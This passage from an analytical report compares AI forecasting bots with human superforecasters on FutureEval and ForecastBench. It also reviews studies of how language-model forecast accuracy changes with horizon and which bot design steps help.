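Individually, the Pros look stronger than the team scores suggest. They took six of the top ten places on Wilson's combined list in summer, including the first four, and nine of the top ten in spring. If ten Pros and the ten best bots were equally good and had independent luck, Pros would fill the first four places only about 4% of the time. But the Pros could read one another's forecasts in spring. If they could in summer too, their scores would tend to rise and fall together, which would make a run of Pros at the top more likely by chance. Sharing forecasts also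 means that an individual Pro's score partly reflects the other Pros' work.

The bots that led the Cup in August had already competed against the Pros in spring. On the shared questions, the best Pro averaged 25.3 peer points, cassi 17.4 and manticAI 12.9. The Cup's August leader, laertes, was on the bot team but did not make the top twenty on the individual list. The rules allow makers to improve their bots, so all three may have been better by summer. Still, a bot can evidently lead the Cup without being as good as the best Pros.

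A bot can also win one season without being better than the best humans. If five bots and five people of equal skill are in contention, a bot comes first half the time. Unlike FutureEval, the Cup also rewards constant updating, which could put a bot ahead of a Pro whose judgment is just as good.

### How ForecastBench compares 2024 with 2026

ForecastBench tests AI systems about every two weeks. Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Half are market questions, from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, notes that models cannot have learned the answers in training because nobody knows the outcomes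 yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like forecasting because many of them are about one-off events. Dataset questions suit language models because answering them mostly requires looking up data and working out base rates (how often something has happened in the past).

ForecastBench compares bots with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 521 of their dataset questions and 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved.

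ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty is easiest to follow for market questions:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

The market's score is what someone would have got by submitting the market price as a forecast. On the 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters beat the market, with a Brier score of 0.0830 against 0.1003 (lower is better). The difference, −0.0173, is their adjusted score. An entry from the company Cassi AI, which shares its name with one of the leading bots in the Cup, had an adjusted score of −0.0220 on its own later set of questions.

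To turn this into a score out of 100, ForecastBench adds back the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and applies this formula:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The overall score is the average of the indexes for market and dataset questions, which is 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi AI. Cassi AI's lead on market questions could easily be luck. The two adjusted scores differ by 0.0047, and Dominus's intervals imply that this difference has a standard error of about 0.012.

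This method compares bots with superforecasters, though the two groups never answered the same questions. The superforecasters have not answered the 2026 questions, and a 2026 model can't fairly answer those from 2024, because it may have learned the outcomes in training. The method instead measures each group against the market. This assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in both years. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, a bot that beats the market by as much as the superforecasters did is the better forecaster, while the same margin is less impressive if markets have become less accurate.

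Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them. Comparing results from 2024 and 2026 then depends on a series of models that answered overlapping sets of questions, and errors can build up from one model to the next.

Comparing index scores from different dates can also mislead. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although neither their forecasts nor their margin over the market had changed. The score fell because harder questions had entered the pool, which raised the number that ForecastBench adds back for everyone.

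### The finding of likely parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Parity here means that there was no statistically significant difference between the two, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so there was almost no evidence that its accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. Two systems from xAI and one from Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which are also not statistically significant but would be unsurprising if those systems were a little worse than the superforecasters.

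Cassi AI's system was also the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

As in FutureEval, only specialised systems have caught up with top human forecasters. Harford reports that superforecasters average 68.9 on the overall index, ordinary people 62.8, and standard language models a little over 61. Alexander estimates that standard models are about six months behind the specialised ones.

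The institute cautioned in its announcement that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap so much that parity is a better reading than an AI lead. It promised new superforecaster forecasts and new dataset questions for fall 2026. In September, Harford wrote that more human forecasts were coming, and on 19 November Alexander was still citing the July announcement. No results from the new round appear to have been published by early December, so the comparison still depends on forecasts 39 people made in July 2024.

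### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer, replied within days. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, argues that the 2024 forecasts are old and don't reflect how superforecasters work. The 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research from Tetlock's tournaments found that teams consistently beat individuals.

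This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it can't explain the bots' success in general. Taking the median of 39 forecasts already removes many individual errors, though it can't replace discussion. More importantly, FutureEval, which collects new human forecasts every season and lets the Pros discuss the questions, also showed a near-tie in 2026. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's reports that Pros led by a large margin, because the spring result was not yet public.

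Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. Two of the institute's own examples of market questions were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer either fairly well using a sports database or climate records, but Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. If bots are weaker on those questions, a benchmark with few of them would overstate how well bots would forecast for such clients.

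Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Several superforecasters added that this would not mean much. One pointed out that with so many systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass the superforecasters' score by luck. That is a good reason to distrust a single narrow lead, but luck is a less convincing explanation when 17 submissions have passed that score, even if three of them came from the same company.

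The most serious criticism is that the bots may be following the market instead of forecasting. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price along with each market question, and the institute had found that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system only matched the market, and its written explanations cited market trackers as a main source.

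Good Judgment contrasts this with its own record. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but one success is weak evidence, because a 92% forecast of something that happens isn't an obvious mistake. On Metaculus's scale, a forecast of 99.9% would have scored about 8 points more than a forecast of 92%, but over 400 points less if the Fed had held rates. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions, which would be much better evidence, but there are only eight scheduled meetings a year.

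### Can anyone beat the market price?

Dominus examined the copying question with 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench. The analysis compares the market's accuracy with that of 527 entrants, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. To see how much luck could matter, Dominus redrew each entrant's questions at random 2,000 times, then corrected for running so many tests at once. Of the 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better.

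Dominus describes this as the price shown to entrants, but the calculation uses a newer one. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and scores them against the price on the due date. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. An entrant who copied the price in the prompt would therefore fall short of the standard, so the figure of 442 probably overstates how many did worse than copying.

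A comparison on the published leaderboard avoids this problem. Copying the older price would earn about 70.9 on the index, and 204 of 273 entries, still three quarters, scored no higher than that. When Dominus asked about the choice of price, the institute replied that the due-date price is the right standard for systems on this leaderboard because they have tools and other aids.

ForecastBench's own test models did much better when given the market price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored higher by repeating the price, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average.

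The two forecasters at the centre of the argument, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), each beat the market when tested alone. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two without correcting for the other 525, because other people had already singled them out. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but it is weaker for Cassi AI's system. The institute singled that system out because it had scored so well on market questions, so its selection may partly reflect luck.

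Even so, copying the market price cannot explain a score of 76.6, because a pure copier would get about 71. Cassi AI's system may well start from the price, but if its lead over the market is real, it must also have some skill at choosing when to depart from it. The superforecasters could see the price too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The market score therefore measures how much both humans and bots can improve on an existing forecast. On about half of the questions there is little room to improve, because the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

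FutureEval is less open to this objection because it hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so they can't copy them. A bot can still look up the market price of a similar question elsewhere.

### From months to years

FutureEval and ForecastBench use different questions and human panels, and have different weaknesses, but both found a near-tie in 2026. This is good evidence that the best bots are now about as accurate as top humans at forecasting events weeks or months ahead, at least on the kinds of questions used in such projects.

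Neither FutureEval nor ForecastBench has tested these bots on questions that take years to resolve. The spring FutureEval questions opened from 7 January and resolved by the end of May, so every forecast covered less than five months. On ForecastBench, a system can appear on the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after it submits its forecasts, once 225 dataset questions have resolved, and on the main leaderboard after 50 days. The 17 submissions that ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July had been scored mainly on very short-range questions.

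Cassi AI's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026 and passed the superforecasters on market questions 50 days later, on 29 June. When Dominus analysed it on 11 August, its oldest forecasts were three months old, while the superforecasters' were two years old. The market-question comparison therefore compares bot forecasts over at most three months with human forecasts over up to two years.

Subtracting the market's error should remove some of this difference, because market forecasts are also less accurate for distant events. It removes all of the difference only if a good forecaster's advantage over the market is the same at every horizon. Dominus checked whether market uncertainty differed between the human questions and the others, and found that correcting for this hardly changed the superforecasters' score. Nobody seems to have made the same check for horizon. The 33 market questions from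 2024 that had not resolved are missing, and they probably include most of those with the longest horizons.

Good Judgment has proposed a new competition with regular updates, questions from real decision-makers and a range of time horizons. It would provide better data than either existing project, but not quickly, because a two-year forecast that a bot made in May 2026 resolves in May 2028.

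## How does language models' accuracy change as the horizon grows?

Everyone's forecasts usually get worse as the horizon grows, so a fall in language models' accuracy does not by itself show that bots lose ground to the best people. Suppose a bot's average Brier score is 0.10 on one-week questions and 0.20 on four-month ones. The bot loses ground to a top human who scores 0.12 and 0.18, but not to one who scores 0.12 and 0.22.

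Most studies that score language models at several horizons compare the models with each other or with simple statistical rules. These studies can suggest how a bot might lose its lead at long range, but they can't show that people would be ahead.

### How quickly accuracy falls

Computer games make the decline easier to measure, because researchers can pause a game, ask about several later dates, and then play on to get the answers at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark ForecastBench-Sim, or FBSim, works this way. Its first version (Lee, Merrill and Karger 2026, *ForecastBench-Sim*) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Several civilizations, all run by the game's own software, build cities, discover technologies and go to war. The researchers pause each game at turn 60 and give the language model a report of about 300 lines on the state of the world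 and its history. The model then makes forecasts for seven horizons, every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270. It can't look up the answers or have learned them in training, because each game is new.

On yes/no questions, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at the nearest horizon and 0.264 at the farthest. The score at the farthest horizon was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Their worst score, 0.287, came at the fifth horizon rather than the farthest. The models made very few mistakes when asked about facts in the report, so misreading it can't explain the worse scores at longer horizons.

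Longer horizons are sometimes easier. For the second version of its benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated epidemic in a region of 5,000 people. The models saw the first 20 days and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or by day 60. The researchers replayed each epidemic 1,000 times to find out how likely each result was, then calculated each model's excess error, which is its error beyond that of a forecaster who knew the true chances. Without vaccination, the excess error averaged 272 people at day 40 and 245 at day 60, probably because the epidemic had nearly run its course by then. With a vaccination campaign, it rose from 153 to 191.

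### When stronger models did worse

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on about 330 of FBSim's numerical questions at each horizon. The models forecast a civilization's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies or overall score. For each question, they gave five numbers, which the result should have a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below.

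The researchers scored these answers with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes in the whole range of possible results:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

Here y is the actual result, and F(z) is the probability the model gave to a result of z or less. The term 1(z ≥ y) equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will the result be z or less?" over every possible threshold z. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

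Suppose a civilization ends up with 10 cities. A model that was certain of 14 scores 4, the size of its error. A model that gave a 50% chance each to 10 and 20 cities scores 0.25 for each of the 10 steps from 10 to 20, or 2.5 in total. If it had split its probability evenly between 10 and 40 cities, it would have scored 7.5, because 40 is three times as far from the correct number as 20 is.

Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by general capability, using Epoch AI's index of results on many benchmarks, and compared this ranking with the ranking by accuracy. The correlation is +1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because a lower CRPS is better, the researchers flipped the sign of the correlation between capability and CRPS, so that a positive number always means that stronger models forecast better.

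The correlation was +0.67 at the nearest horizon and −0.42 at the farthest. Stronger models thus tended to be more accurate 30 turns ahead and less accurate 210 turns ahead. On yes/no questions about the same kind of game, Lee and colleagues found a positive correlation at all seven horizons, including these four:

| Turns ahead | Numerical questions (28 models) | Yes/no questions (31 models) |
|---|---|---|
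| 30 | +0.67 | +0.63 |
| 150 | −0.36 | +0.29 |
| 180 | −0.32 | +0.46 |
| 210 | −0.42 | +0.56 |

These correlations compare the models only with each other, so they don't measure how well the models forecast relative to humans at any horizon.

The reversal is also less certain than it looks from the headline numbers, because the 95% interval for the −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02 and only just excludes zero. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of models but not in the choice of games. According to the June description of the benchmark, the numerical questions come from just 11 games, so a few unusual wars could have affected many of the answers.

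### Quantities that can collapse

The reversal comes from quantities that can grow for a long time and then collapse. The treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48% of cases. At the farthest horizon, all four had negative correlations, from −0.46 for the treasury to −0.10 for cities. Correlations were positive for the number of technologies (+0.22), which cannot fall, and the overall score (+0.12), which has a limited range. Only the treasury's correlation was statistically significant on its own. The other three had a combined correlation of −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

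Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to the high end of the forecasts. Stronger models responded to growth by raising their 90% figures to allow for much more of it, while their 10% figures hardly moved. When growth stopped, the high figures were far above the result, and CRPS penalises distance. Overall, though, the models' 90% figures were too low too often. At the farthest horizon, 39% of results for these four quantities were above them, compared with 10% for a well-calibrated forecaster. The stronger models were closer to 10%, but they still scored worse because they overshot by so much when they were wrong.

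Stronger models did worse only when growth accelerated before the collapse. The researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew faster and faster until an intervention brought them down, and the correlation was −0.62. When they used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, it was +0.61.

The scoring rule matters as much as the horizon. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same numerical forecasts for the four collapsible quantities into yes/no forecasts, the correlation became +0.50. The example with the cities shows how this can happen. The model that divides its probability between 10 and 20 and the one that divides it between 10 and 40 both give a 50% chance of more than 15 cities. They get the same Brier score, although the second forecast's CRPS is three times as bad. The Cup's logarithmic score would also be the same for both, because each gave a 50%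 chance to what happened. On a real numerical question in the Cup, entrants draw a curve, and a wider curve would usually score somewhat lower because it leaves less probability near the right answer. The weakness that FBSim exposed might therefore lose a bot few points in the Cup, and none on yes/no questions.

Merrill and colleagues tested the models on real measles data over horizons close to the Cup's. They gave the models 12 weeks of case counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, without saying what the numbers were, and asked them to forecast the following weeks. Over 1,339 such series, the correlation was +0.64 at two weeks, reached zero at about eight, and was −0.41 at twenty, which is slightly longer than a Cup season. But when the models were given one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation at twenty weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08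 among the 23 models in that comparison. A bot in the Cup is always told what the question is about and can also read the news.

The reversal did not recur when the institute tested newer models. In November, Lee and colleagues reported results for 24 models on a new set of Freeciv games, with 1,000 continuations of each. On numerical questions the correlation was +0.59 overall and positive at every horizon, including the farthest, 150 turns ahead, where the earlier study had found −0.36. The change could be due to the models, to the scoring against many continuations instead of one, or to the questions, which now included counts such as how many cities a civilization would capture. Nobody has yet separated these explanations, so it would be unwise to assume that the strongest models of late 2026 forecast less accurately than weaker ones at long range.

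### Losing ground to simple rules

One of the November tests comes closer to the Cup claim because it compares models with a fixed opponent. It uses Micropolis, an open-source version of SimCity. Lee and colleagues let 15 cities run without a mayor, stopped each at two points, and asked about the situation 3, 5, 7 and 10 game years later. The opponent was a simple baseline that bases its forecasts on other cities. For a yes/no question, its forecast is the share of cases in which the same event happened elsewhere. For a numerical question, it adds the changes seen elsewhere to the city's present value.

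Their published scores show how many of the 24 models beat this baseline at the nearest and farthest horizons:

| Type of question | Models ahead at 3 game years | Models ahead at 10 game years |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 20 | 7 |
| Yes/no, true chance of 5% or less | 18 | 8 |
| Yes/no, true chance between 5% and 95% | 16 | 14 |

As the horizon grew, most models went from beating the baseline to losing to it on numerical and rare-event questions, while little changed on ordinary yes/no questions. The strongest models still beat the baseline, but by a smaller margin. On numerical questions, Claude Fable's excess error was about 40% below the baseline's at three game years and about 20% below it at ten.

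This pattern resembles the reported split in the Cup, with a statistical rule in place of the top humans. But the baseline used replays of the other cities, which the models did not have. The mix of yes/no questions also changed with the horizon, because an event that is rare within three years may be fairly likely within ten. In Freeciv, the comparable baseline beat every model on numerical questions by a wide margin, so the models had no lead to lose as the horizon grew.

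Company accounts give a stronger example of a widening gap, over horizons of up to five years. Johnson, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma*, showed three leading language models three years of a company's accounts, without its name, and asked for the next 20 quarters. They compared the answers with those of Forma, a very small model that they had trained only on accounts. Their main measure was:

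R² = 1 − (squared errors of the forecast) / (squared errors from assuming the average change)

A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than assuming that every company changes by the average amount. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the language models, scored 32.5% one quarter ahead and 7.8% twenty quarters ahead. On the same companies, Forma's score fell from 38.0% to 23.7%, so it kept over 60% of its score while Claude kept about 24%.

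Leaked answers can't explain this result, because the language models' training data covers most of the test years, 2010 to 2024, and a leak would have helped them. The choice of measure explains part of it. On absolute error, which gives less weight to very large misses, the language models were only about 4% to 6% worse than a version of Forma built for that measure. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the language models were forecasting the typical outcome, which can be far from the average when a few companies change enormously.

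Johnson and colleagues did not include human forecasters, and their language models could not search for news. The gap they found also widened mostly at horizons longer than the Cup's. A Cup season is only slightly longer than one quarter, the horizon at which the gap was smallest. Their result gives reason to doubt language models' five-year forecasts, but it does less to explain who led on the Cup's August questions.

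### Stock prices point both ways

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the stocks of large American companies, over horizons from one trading day to 126 (about six months). The models could look up prices, indicators and news from before the forecast date. A forecast scored 0 if its direction was wrong and up to 100 if its direction was right, depending on how close it was to the actual change. For example, a forecast of a 3% rise scored 75 if the price rose 5%.

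The researchers had trained two fairly small models for this task, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both did worse at longer horizons, while GLM-5.3, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better:

| Model | 1–10 trading days (232 tasks) | 21–126 trading days (164 tasks) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B | 49.3 | 43.7 | −5.6 |
| Trained 30B | 56.4 | 52.3 | −4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 | +8.5 |

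The two declines are small enough to be due to chance. Judging by the published averages, scores on individual tasks probably have a standard deviation of about 35 points. The difference between the average scores on the 232 short tasks and the 164 long ones would then have a standard error of about 3.6 points, or more if many stocks moved together.

GLM-5.3's improvement is harder to attribute to luck, but its training data may have included some of the answers. Z.ai released the model on 14 August 2026, six weeks after the last forecast date in the test and over a year after the first. Training data is more likely to mention that a company's shares rose sharply over half a year than how they moved on a particular day, so leaked answers could help most at long horizons. GLM-5.3 scored 28 on tasks from March to June 2026, which implies an average of about 64 on the earlier ones. A simple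 rule that extends past price trends scored about 42 in both periods. Leaked answers would produce this pattern, though it may have other causes.

The selection of tasks is also a problem, because Guo and colleagues kept a task only if the evidence available at the time supported what later happened to the price. In the last period, 130 of 412 candidates passed. On all 412, GLM-5.3's score fell from 28 to 19 and the 30B model's from 54 to 35. Because the screening used the outcome, it could easily have removed different kinds of tasks at short and long horizons. The study does show that two language models can rank differently at different horizons on the same tasks. The 30B model was 7.5 points ahead of GLM-5.3 at short range and 5.1 behind at long range, so it is risky to treat all bots as alike at long range.

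### Language models against professional economists

Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters to predict inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of this survey, from 2013 to 2025, in the roles of 2,368 fictional experts, and compared its median answer with the human panel's. They gave it the date, recent economic data and the bank's latest press release. The roles made no measurable difference to its accuracy.

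For the rounds from 2013 to 2023, the average errors in percentage points were:

| Horizon | Inflation: GPT-4o / humans | GDP growth: GPT-4o / humans | Unemployment: GPT-4o / humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Next year | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
| Two years ahead | 1.02 / 1.03 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Long term (about five years) | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

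Both GPT-4o and the human forecasters mostly became less accurate as the horizon grew, and the humans did not gain an advantage. If anything, the pattern is the opposite of the one reported for the Cup. On unemployment, the humans' error was half of GPT-4o's for the current year, but the two were level from two years ahead. GPT-4o had one large lead, on GDP growth two years ahead, but it disappeared at the longest horizon.

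That lead is weak evidence, because GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and so included most of the answers. An economist forecasting 2020 growth in early 2018 could not have known about the pandemic, but GPT-4o's training data covered it, and an instruction to answer as if it were 2018 may not have kept that information out of its forecast. In individual comparisons on GDP two years ahead, GPT-4o won 26%, lost 28% and tied the rest. Its lower average error must therefore have come from a minority of forecasts on which the humans were far off, as one would expect if it drew on training data about a few shocks.

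Only the six rounds from 2024 and 2025 are free of this problem, and they cover just the current and the next year. On inflation, the humans were much more accurate for the current year (an error of 0.01 against 0.10), while GPT-4o was more accurate for the next (0.13 against 0.19). On unemployment, GPT-4o was more accurate for the current year and the humans for the next. Six rounds are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-4o is also far weaker than the models behind the 2026 bots, and it could not do its own research.

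The other studies offer even less evidence about people. Lee and colleagues tried FBSim on ten members of the public, who answered 24 numerical questions about two games. The group's combined forecast scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. The participants were not expert forecasters and answered different questions from the models, so the trial doesn't show whether good human forecasters lose less accuracy than models at long range.

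### The missing comparison on ForecastBench

ForecastBench includes forecasts from leading bots and from superforecasters, but nobody appears to have published the two groups' scores by horizon. The overall scores can't replace that breakdown, because the bots' forecasts covered much shorter periods than the superforecasters'.

An analyst could start with the existing data by keeping only the superforecasters' market questions from July 2024 that resolved within three months. The analyst could then compare the superforecasters' margin over the market on these questions with the bots' margin at the same horizon. The result would be imprecise, because even the full set of resolved questions is too small to show whether Cassi AI's system or the superforecasters are more accurate. One-year forecasts can't be compared until May 2027, when the first ones from Cassi AI's leading entry come due.

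## What do bots do well on short-range questions?

Bots do well on short-range questions largely because they can find and read published information quickly, and do so for every question. When an outcome is only days or weeks away, official documents and news reports often already contain most of what will decide it. Bots may also do well partly because most forecasting questions resolve No, so a forecaster can score fairly well by assuming that nothing will change.

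### One question from start to finish

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes a full record of what one bot searched for, read and concluded. The bot was Claude Opus 4.6 with tools for searching a saved copy of the web from October 2025. The question was whether ASUU, the union of Nigerian university lecturers, would declare a nationwide strike between 15 October and 31 December that lasted at least seven days.

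The bot first noted that, under the rules, the union's national leadership had to call the strike and the strike had to begin inside the window. It then found that lecturers had already been on strike for seven days, and concluded that the answer was Yes. It noticed only later that this strike had begun on 13 October, two days too early to count. Metaculus (2026) reports that bot makers often see their bots mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain forecast, and recommends adding an explicit check. The bot's final forecast was 72%, and the answer was No. On Metaculus's scale, a forecast of 99% would have scored about 333 points less.

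The bot ran ten searches and opened seven articles. It found that the union had threatened an indefinite strike, that local branches were voting to continue, and that talks had made progress on five of seven demands. A run like this typically takes five or six minutes and costs about 55 cents with this model.

For a base rate, the bot noted that warning strikes had usually led to indefinite ones in recent disputes, but it didn't count the cases. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) argues that search agents often fall into "narrative aggregation", roughly, building a story from the evidence instead of estimating a probability step by step. The scaffold it proposes sets a base probability, then records how much each further factor changes it. A stronger bot that Liptay and colleagues built gave the strike a 30% probability. Its forecast took into account, among other things, that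 the union usually allows the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December.

### From several forecasts to one probability

Most tournament bots make several forecasts and combine them, because a language model can give a different answer each time. If k independent runs have a standard deviation of σ, averaging them improves the expected Brier score by:

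gain = σ² × (1 − 1/k)

Liptay and colleagues ran their Opus bot eight times on 200 hard questions and found that its forecasts typically had a standard deviation of 0.08 across runs, so averaging all eight would improve the Brier score by about 0.006. But averaging can't remove an error that every run shares. A second run on the Nigerian question gave 75%.

Combining different models can help more, if they make different mistakes. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the startup Mantic reports that its best mix of five forecasts drew on four models. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace because it was accurate and agreed less with the others.

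Many bot makers then correct the result using the bot's past record. A common method is Platt scaling:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the bot's forecast, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b are the values that would have worked best on past questions. If a is 0 and b is 0.8, a forecast of 80% becomes 75% and one of 20% becomes 25%, which helps correct a bot's overconfidence. A b above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. In an analysis by Metaculus, Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions. Fitting a and b takes many resolved questions, and bot makers have far more with horizons of weeks than of years.

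Some makers also cap their bots' forecasts, for example at 3% and 97%. Lowering a forecast from 99% to 97% loses 2 points if it is right and gains 110 if it is wrong. The cap therefore raises the bot's average score if more than about 1.8% of its 99% forecasts are wrong. It hurts most on questions that are practically settled, where 99% is usually justified, but it also limits the damage from misreading the rules.

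Finally, the bot can repeat the whole process whenever there is news, which also earns it points in the Cup for keeping its forecast current.

### When the answer is partly in print

Preseen's work on the Ethiopian election shows why research can matter so much at short range. Once the election board had published results, a forecaster only had to find the documents and interpret them correctly, rather than predict how people would vote. The documents were in Amharic, though, which probably put off many of the people in the Cup. De Neufville argues that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week.

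Preseen's bot monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel. Papal trips take planning, so an announcement strongly suggests that a trip will happen, and the lack of one just before the deadline strongly suggests that it won't. Half a year earlier, the same newsletters would probably have been much less useful. De Neufville doesn't give the bot's forecasts or scores on either question, so it is hard to tell how much this work helped.

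Numerical questions can also be partly settled before they close. One question in the spring bot tournament asked for the average American petrol price in April 2026. Suppose the price averaged $4.10 over the first 20 days. For the month to average $4.20, the last ten days would have to average $4.40. A bot that finds the daily prices and does this calculation can rule out most of the range, which it could not have done on 1 March.

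Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested how much searching helps as the outcome approaches. They asked ten models about 150 markets on the prediction exchange Kalshi, at five points between each market's opening and its close, with and without web search. The models could not see the market price. For the median market, the first point was about 88 days before the close and the last was about one day before. The measure was:

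skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

Search raised the models' skill by an average of 0.06 at the first point, 0.23 halfway through and 1.18 at the last. These figures exaggerate the trend, because the market's error shrinks as the close approaches, so the same improvement adds more to skill. But search would have helped less at the end than at the start only if the market's error had fallen by more than about 95%.

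The benefit of search also depended on the subject. Search helped all ten models on economic questions, where official statistics often settle the answer, but it made seven of the ten worse on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search but fell far behind when it used search. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that recent news sometimes makes forecasts worse, for example because a model gives too much weight to a rumour.

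Compared with the market, however, the models did best at long range. Four of the ten beat the price just after the market opened, and none did just before it closed. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri suggest that early prices reflect few trades, while late prices already include most of what a search can find. Research may therefore help a bot more against individual Cup entrants, many of whom haven't read the latest news, than against a busy market. The study gives no confidence intervals, and its models were older than those of summer 2026.

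### Which steps matter most

After each bot tournament, Metaculus asks the makers how their bots work. grace_mclain (2026), in *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, reports that 39 makers answered the fall 2025 survey, of whom 29 had won prizes. The winners used 1.75 research sources on average and the others used 1.00, according to Metaculus. Several other habits also seemed to go with success, but most of these links were weaker or absent when Metaculus repeated the survey in spring 2026:

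| Habit | Fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | Correlation of +0.42 with score | +0.19 |
| Looking up similar questions | 34% of winners, no non-winners | +0.34 |
| Working out base rates explicitly | Correlation of +0.38 among winners | +0.02 |
| Capping forecasts | Correlation of +0.48 among winners | −0.03 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners | −0.19 |
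| Calling language models more often | About 28 calls per question for winners, 7 for others | +0.20 |

None of the 33 features in the spring survey had a statistically significant link with the score after Metaculus corrected for testing so many. The habits could still be useful, because with about 41 bots, a measured correlation of +0.02 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.3. Some of the fall figures also compare winners only with other winners, so the two surveys don't measure quite the same thing.

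Even a significant correlation would not show that a habit caused the higher scores. Makers who pay for several research sources may also have spent more time on their bots or used better models. Only prize winners had to answer the survey, so the sample overrepresents successful bots.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a longer-reasoning version, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher for all eight. It also ran an older model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven different search setups, one of which had no search. No search provider was clearly the best, and even the bot without search was not clearly worse than the one with the usual news service.

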